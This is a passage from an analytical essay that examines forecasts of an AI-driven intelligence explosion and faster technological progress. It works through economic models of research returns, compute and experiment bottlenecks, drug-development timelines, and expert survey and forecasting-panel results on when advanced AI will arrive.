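Progress can be very fast even as it slows. If software had been doubling every three months before AI took over the research, then with r = 0.8 it would double faster than that for about a year and a half and improve 2,000-fold. In the accelerating case, a factor not included in the equation would have to stop the growth before month 15.

### Estimates of r

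Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. It then adjusts this estimate for the differences between that past research and a future in which AI does the research on fixed hardware.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
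| --- | --- |
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new, larger hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgement calls. The first adjustment multiplies r by 2, a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would give a final estimate of 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

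Davidson and Houlden give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is why they say progress would "probably (~60%)" accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues get a return of about 1 from a shorter calculation. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year while research effort also tripled. But they also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make the return 2.1. Their measure of effort includes the computing used for experiments as well as researchers, so the return to AI labour alone, with computing held fixed, would be lower. It is unclear from the data whether software progress would accelerate, because the central estimates are so close to 1 and the inputs are so uncertain.

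### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They expect software progress to immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggested figures of 10 to 28, but they chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

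After the jump, progress speeds up or slows down according to r, which falls as software approaches a ceiling. The model assumes that this ceiling is between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the starting level. The estimate is based partly on a comparison with human learning, which takes about 10²⁴ operations per person, while the model assumes that training the first such AI system takes 10²⁸. The rest is largely guesswork about how much better than a human brain a learning system could be.

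| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year figures depend more on the initial jump in the speed of software progress than on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress and hardware the other half, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would deliver that in one year, without any further acceleration. Their distribution gives a 60% probability that the initial jump exceeds six, and a 17% probability that it exceeds 20, which is enough for ten years of overall progress in one year. Both probabilities are close to the results of the full simulation, so the initial jump is the first assumption to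 examine for anyone who doubts the one-year figures.

Relating these numbers to superintelligence requires another guess. Six years of progress would raise effective compute about a million-fold. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that the resulting AI researchers would exceed the best human expert by three times the gap between that expert and a median one. They say they have little faith in the specific numbers. Their model gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

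The simulation assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. It also holds computing power constant, which is a conservative assumption because companies would probably keep buying chips.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips does not. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing. Give the two equal weight and write

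R = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where L is labour and C is computing for experiments, both starting at 1. The table shows what happens to research effort when labour rises 900-fold and computing stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Maximum with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no maximum |
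| 2 | 240 times | no maximum |

If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing without more experiments, and r falls towards zero however good the AI is. There can still be a substantial burst of progress before that happens. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1, so there is no hard limit on what extra labour can achieve, but each doubling of it helps less than it would if computing doubled too.

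In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, a company with ten times the computing can't run ten times as many useful experiments, and past growth in computing relieved the shortage less than its size suggests.

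AI companies use a lot of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. This heavy use shows that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show that researchers need as many as they run.

Those who expect an explosion reply that AI researchers could use less computing by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and wasting fewer on bugs. *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing, and they answered about 40%. That suggests a fair amount of flexibility. But in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, computing per unit of research labour falls by a factor of 900, a far larger drop than those researchers have experienced.

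A shortage of computing power may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs (about 2.5x a year) than for small ones (about 1.5x). If new algorithms help only at larger scales, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop benefiting from them. Alternatively, researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, in which case they could start looking for other kinds.

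### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

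Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the related prediction that applying more agents and computing power to a problem will produce more and more repetition and waste. In the model above, this would mean a low or falling λ. It also predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

To produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the loop would also have to improve more than research skill. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could run for years and produce systems far better than people at programming, mathematics and optimisation without producing comparable wisdom or social skill, especially if those depend on data that are slow to collect. But a narrow system might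 discover a much better learning algorithm, which could let the broad capabilities catch up quickly.

### Measuring the loop

AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says "We are not there yet". Other writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, so many claims about it are hard to compare.

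Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey gave figures of 1.4 to 2.
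- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures suggest a speed-up, but none of them measures the speed of progress. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people are unreliable judges of their own productivity. A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI made experienced programmers slower. OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in a share also means little without the starting share, which the report leaves out.

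To test whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from better algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. They take the return to research to be 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, where multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by

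1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, as they believe, each point raised their productivity by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and that a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in total research effort, since labour is only one input.

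The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is plausible but sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the fourfold estimate, at 9%, is above it. A twofold gain, at the top of METR's survey, works out at 4% per point, which is below the threshold in both cases. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those was worth 17%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

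The steady rise of the ECI since late 2024 does not rule one out either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, like that of a disease, and finds that improvements can begin to compound before any acceleration is visible. In the case with r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, a change much too small to see in the first few doublings with measurements as rough as METR's time horizons. Data from inside the companies, particularly on how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, would show the compounding sooner, but the companies publish very little of this.

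## Whether AI could bring a century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that better AI software would probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years. Software doesn't by itself produce new medicines, materials or machines, but they expect it to supply an enormous amount of labour for the research behind them. Their ten years begin soon after parity, the point when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do.

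### How fast research effort grows

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold. They assume that developers could use all of this gain to reduce the computing each copy of a model needs, and so run ten times as many copies of an equally able model. The computing available to run AI systems also grows 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year.

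This growth has little effect on total research while AI does a small part of it. Suppose AI systems do the work of 100,000 experts in a world with ten million human researchers. They add 1% to the total, but if their effort grows 25-fold a year, they match the humans 17 months later. From then on, total effort grows almost as fast as AI effort.

The table shows yearly growth now and in two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not start a self-sustaining loop of software improvement.

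| | Now | Conservative | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 4.5 times | no growth | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Inference compute | 2.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 25 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | | 10⁷ times | 10¹⁴ times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, a figure they get by dividing AI effort's annual growth of 2,400% by human effort's 4%. Measured in doublings, which suit exponential growth better, AI effort grows about 82 times faster. The choice of measure affects their claim that AI progress could slow by a factor of 100 and total research effort would still grow far faster than before. Dividing the 2,400% by 100 gives growth of 24% a year, but dividing the number of doublings per year by 100 gives only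 3.3%, which is slower than human effort grows now.

The assumption about how many more copies better training allows is also generous. According to a note in the paper, developers need a fourfold gain in effective training compute to halve a model's running cost by shrinking it. On that basis, the conservative scenario's 2.5-fold gain in algorithms gives only 1.6 times as many copies, and AI effort grows 3.2-fold a year instead of fivefold.

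### From effort to technology

To convert effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation of the same form as the one for AI software:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology in the whole economy and R is research effort. The values λ = 0.75 (for duplicated work) and β = 2.4 (for ideas getting harder to find) come from Bloom and colleagues. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies A by about 3.5, so A would have to grow by the same factor in the decade.

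Progress at ten times the usual speed means growth of 12.5% a year. To reach that rate immediately, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort instead grows at a steady rate from the start, the estimate is that it must double every year, or increase about 1,000-fold over the decade.

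A reader can check this by solving the equation. If effort grows at a continuous rate x and A starts at 1, then after ten years

A^β = 1 + 0.03 × (e^(10λx) − 1) / (λx),

and the years of progress are ln A / 0.0125. A century requires effort to grow 2.2-fold a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade. That is more than MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, but far less than the ten-million-fold growth in their conservative case. For that case they get more than 300 years of progress, and the formula gives about 280.

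### The role of experiments

So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which laboratories, equipment and physical work account for 30% of research and do not grow at all. They allow for this by raising the required growth in AI effort tenfold, to 10,000-fold. In the formula the requirement is about 80,000-fold, which is still well below ten million. (Their text gives ten billion for the conservative case, but their own table and the growth rates in it give ten million.)

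This version sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, σ, to 1, so extra thinking always helps. The next table changes only σ, keeping the conservative growth of AI effort and the 30% share.

| Need for experiments and equipment | Years of progress in the decade |
| --- | --- |
| None | 280 |
| 30% share, σ = 1 | 170 |
| 30% share, σ = 0.8 | at most 83 |
| 30% share, σ = 0.5 | at most 18 |

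The tenfold speed-up depends more on σ than on any other input. Cutting the growth of AI effort from 25-fold a year to fivefold lowers the first row from about 660 years to 280, which is still far more than a century. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.8 rules out a century of progress, however many AI researchers there are, unless the world also builds more laboratories. Even at σ = 1, if AI effort grows only 3.2-fold a year, as the note on running costs implies, the second row falls to about 103 years, which leaves little margin.

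MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to this conclusion in another note, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do. If the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of effort instead of a power of it, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. They accept that on this assumption "the case no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than that, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. It averages about 10.5%, which gives 70 years of progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

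Their main reply is that AI would make much better use of experiments. A company could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing one experiment and analysing its results, replace some experiments with simulations, and build robots to run the others. They also say that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. That is true if progress is averaged across fields, but the faster fields would have to make up for the slower ones. If half of technology keeps its present pace, the other half must advance 19 times as fast for the average to be ten times the present pace.

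### Amodei's compressed century of biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar claim in October 2024 about biology and medicine, a field that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to lag. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in that field within five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The period starts when developers have an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. He thought such an AI could arrive as early as 2026. He expects the progress to include eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

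Amodei doesn't calculate the speed-up from research effort. He asks how much more intelligence would help, given five other things that limit progress:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few results to choose between them
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable for any intelligence
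- human constraints, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's willingness to change their habits
- the laws of physics

He argues that these limits constrain progress less than most biologists think. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and the same few people often make several. Biologists had known about the natural system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. That delay came from a missing idea, so more intelligence could have shortened it. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

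The CRISPR example is good evidence that some important discoveries could have come sooner if somebody had thought of them. But Amodei chose his examples from successes, so we can't tell from them how many clever ideas failed in the laboratory, or how long it took to find out. He does accept a limit on speed. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some experiments must follow others and not everything works the first time.

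### Bottleneck arithmetic

A simple formula describes this limit. If a share s of the time that research takes cannot be shortened, and AI makes the rest a times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/a].

If AI cannot speed up a share s of the work, the overall speed-up stays below 1/s, however fast AI makes the rest. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so s must be below 10%. If s is 5%, AI must make the rest of the work 19 times as fast. If s is 20%, a century of progress takes at least 20 years, and if s is 50%, it takes at least 50.

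Drug development has well-documented stages. Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, put typical lengths on them:

| Stage | Years |
| --- | --- |
| Finding and refining a compound | 4.5 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 |
| Phase II trial, for first signs of benefit | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial, for proof of benefit | 2.5 |
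| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

If AI eliminated all the time spent before human trials, development would still take eight years, making it 1.7 times as fast. If regulators also approved each drug on the day its last trial ended, the trials alone would still take 6.5 years, or 48% of the original time. Development would then be at most 2.1 times as fast, and a century of progress would take at least 48 years. A tenfold speed-up would require getting a drug from first idea to pharmacy in 16 months.

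Amodei thinks that about one year per drug is possible. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, but those trials took place in an epidemic, when infections built up quickly. A one-year trial won't show the benefit of a drug that slows a disease over five years, however strong the drug is. Amodei acknowledges this problem for ageing and hopes for reliable biological markers that would show early whether a treatment works. Researchers would first have to show that the markers predict how long people live.

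The formula applies to a chain of steps in which each has to wait for the last, but it doesn't limit how many chains run at once. If AI produced a thousand good drug candidates, companies could test them all in the same eight years, given enough patients and money. At 13.5 years each, about seven successive generations of drugs fit in a century. A decade has room for only one full generation if development takes eight years, or ten if it takes one year. Even with slow trials, a decade could still deliver a century's worth of new drugs if most of them don't depend on lessons from earlier ones. Amodei believes that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent in this way. That is plausible for laboratory tools, but I doubt it for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where researchers still disagree about the cause and learn a lot from each failed trial.

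### Weak links in the economy

Economists raise the same problem for production as a whole. Charles Jones of Stanford, who helped estimate λ and β, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that the tasks people still do will hold back output even as machines get rapidly better at the others.

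Suppose that σ between tasks is 0.5 and AI makes some tasks unlimited and free. If those tasks account for half the value of output, total output only doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Spread over 30 years, the doubling adds 2.3% a year to growth and the tenfold rise adds 8%. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when few weak links remain. Jones concludes that they would slow AI's effect without cancelling it. He thinks growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost everything. (After the article had reached proofs, Anthropic approached him about a job, and he went on leave from Stanford to work there in June 2026.)

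Some weak links might never disappear. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel asked what would stay scarce. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, named goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. For example, a robot that dances perfectly may not replace a ballerina. This kind of scarcity could hold down measured growth for a long time, but it has much less to do with technology, because a shortage of such services doesn't delay inventions such as better batteries.

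Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. An argument in favour is that the number of AI workers can grow with output, which restores the feedback loop that once linked population to new ideas. They examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

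### Adoption and growth forecasts

Even a finished invention takes time to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it and have good reasons to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around electric motors.

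MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a fixed lag would delay the fast decade but not prevent it. This reply holds for inventions that researchers can develop without wide use, but it is weaker where developers learn from use, because slow adoption then slows invention too. Examples include aircraft and medicines whose rare side effects appear only after millions of people have taken them.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Imas (2026) challenge the growth forecasts common among AI insiders. They mention Amodei's figure of 10 to 15% a year, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that allows for 30% or more, and an Anthropic researcher's advice to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, but their baseline is growth of 4 to 5%, and they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the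 next 10 to 15 years. They add that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

Their baseline would still mean a large acceleration. *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect American growth of under 2% a year for the next decade. If the extra two to three percentage points all came from better technology, technology would advance at 3.25 to 4.25% a year instead of 1.25%, and a century of progress would take 29 to 38 years. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI might add 0.07 points a year to productivity growth. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require adding about 11 points. His estimate assumes limited adoption, so it is a poor guide to a world in which AI systems do most research.

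Moll and Imas don't directly contradict the century-in-a-decade claim, because that decade might start as late as the 2040s. But anyone who expects it to start before 2030 has to explain either why Moll and Imas are wrong or how technology could advance so quickly without output also growing quickly.

### Falling prices and demand

Output could lag behind technology because of demand. In response to the growth debate, the economist John Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). The review contrasts very fast progress in computing with slow progress elsewhere. Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes, but he had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach him from America, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship.

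Whether computing takes over the economy depends on its price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Total spending at price p is proportional to p^(1−ε). When the price falls by 90%, spending drops by 68% if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises by 78% if ε is 1.25. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) thinks ε has been close to 1 for decades, so that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy while its price fell sharply. He thinks AI is slightly more likely to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged than to take over the economy, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

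This objection works well against forecasts of explosive GDP growth, but less well against forecasts of fast technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American farming employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of GDP because it became so productive. AI research could likewise become cheap and still solve a great many problems. Demand matters more to how AI is funded. If spending on AI stops rising as prices fall, companies will stop building data centres, and inference compute won't grow by 2 to 2.5 times a year.

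### Evidence from outside AI research

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so AI should speed it up first, and this seems to be happening. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel saying that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, cannot have confirmed the result yet, because it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if the proof is correct, mathematics has almost no physical bottleneck, so the result is weaker evidence about fields that depend on experiments.

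The clearest success in biology is an older one, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output, though they note that it doesn't reveal everything about a protein that matters for drugs. Drug development as a whole hasn't sped up nearly that much, as the bottleneck formula predicts when only one step of the research gets faster.

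Drug trials have produced encouraging but early results. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease. Both the drug's target and its molecule came from AI systems at the company Insilico Medicine. In the randomised trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The results passed peer review, but each group had only about 18 patients and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The company reports that it went from a target to a compound ready for safety tests in about 18 months, a third of the usual 4.5 years. Saving three years of the 13.5-year total would make development 1.3 times as fast.

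In a larger sample, from software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures described the same developers, about 64% of the work behind a release would not have sped up, and even instant coding would make releases at most 1.6 times as frequent. The real share is uncertain because 180% is the top of a range. It could also fall as AI systems take over testing and review, but they cannot shorten the five years a patient's disease takes to progress.

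## Surveys and forecasting panels

Extrapolating a curve leaves out anything that has no data series, such as future regulation or a training method not yet invented. Survey respondents and forecasting panelists can allow for such things when they estimate a date, but they have seen the same curves, so their answers are not independent evidence. A survey question must also define the threshold being forecast, and a change in wording can move the answer by decades.

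### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to answer questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it. HLMI is a higher bar than human-level AI because machines must also do physical work and cost less than human workers.

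In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some respondents to name the year in which HLMI reaches a given probability, and others to give a probability for a given year. Both questions cover the same information, but the second tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

The average curve reached 50% in 2061 in the first round, 2059 in the second and 2047 in the third. In the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, it reached 50% in 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If researchers had used their evidence well, later revisions should have gone in both directions about equally often. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that researchers have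 been slow to adjust. Some of the change may also come from the sample. In 2023, the year of the biggest shift, AI Impacts went from inviting authors at two publication venues to six, according to its *FAQ*.

Most researchers invited to these surveys don't reply. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The 2023 round had a response rate of 15%, and a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI hadn't bothered to open the survey. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which suggests that respondents' backgrounds are fairly representative but doesn't show whether non-respondents hold different opinions.

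It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If those people expect faster progress, the survey's forecast dates are too late.

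### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. But respondents asked about occupations give much later dates than those asked about tasks.

| Survey | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap in years |
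| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 figures and compares them with those from 2022. The gap has nearly halved in two years, but it is still more than three times as long as the wait for HLMI. AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. The word "occupation" may make people think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" may make them think of things a computer already does. If the wording matters this much, many respondents can't have a settled date in mind.

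AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range. For the 2023 survey, that gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range describes the answers much better than the single year 2047.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that the pace of technological progress would increase dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Respondents also read the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 54% gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being correct.

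Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. A straight line between those answers reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, superintelligence arrives less than a year after superhuman coders. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports similar answers from an earlier poll, conducted in 2012 and 2013, in which the median expert gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty.

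The AI Impacts respondents consider a tenfold speed-up more likely than superintelligence over both periods. They apparently think that a large number of capable machines that fall short of superintelligence could accelerate technology, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue. But machine learning researchers aren't necessarily experts on drug trials or economic growth, so their answers about the speed-up deserve less weight than their answers about AI itself.

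### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, while the Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Because many of the same people answer again, a change in LEAP's results is more likely than a change between AI Impacts' surveys to reflect people changing their minds.

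For its survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

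Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it comes before 2100. Multiplying by 80% turns these into overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Even odds therefore come in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. (This is only approximate, because medians from different questions don't have to belong to the same person.)

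The question is also about what panellists will say, so the answers can be easy to misread. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers including titotal objected, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress".

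The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts was disagreement between experts, and the other half was each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict.

The panel's closest question to the pace of change is how AI in 2040 will compare with earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, a "technology of the century", and another 35% that it will rank with agriculture or higher. Both experts and superforecasters have raised their ratings since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much. These answers are about how much AI will matter, though, and a technology could matter as much as electricity without making research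 ten times as fast.

### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus and change it later. About 1,800 forecasters have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a person. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects and solve interview-level programming problems. Current systems do very well on exams and short programs, so the date probably depends mostly on the model car and the Turing test.

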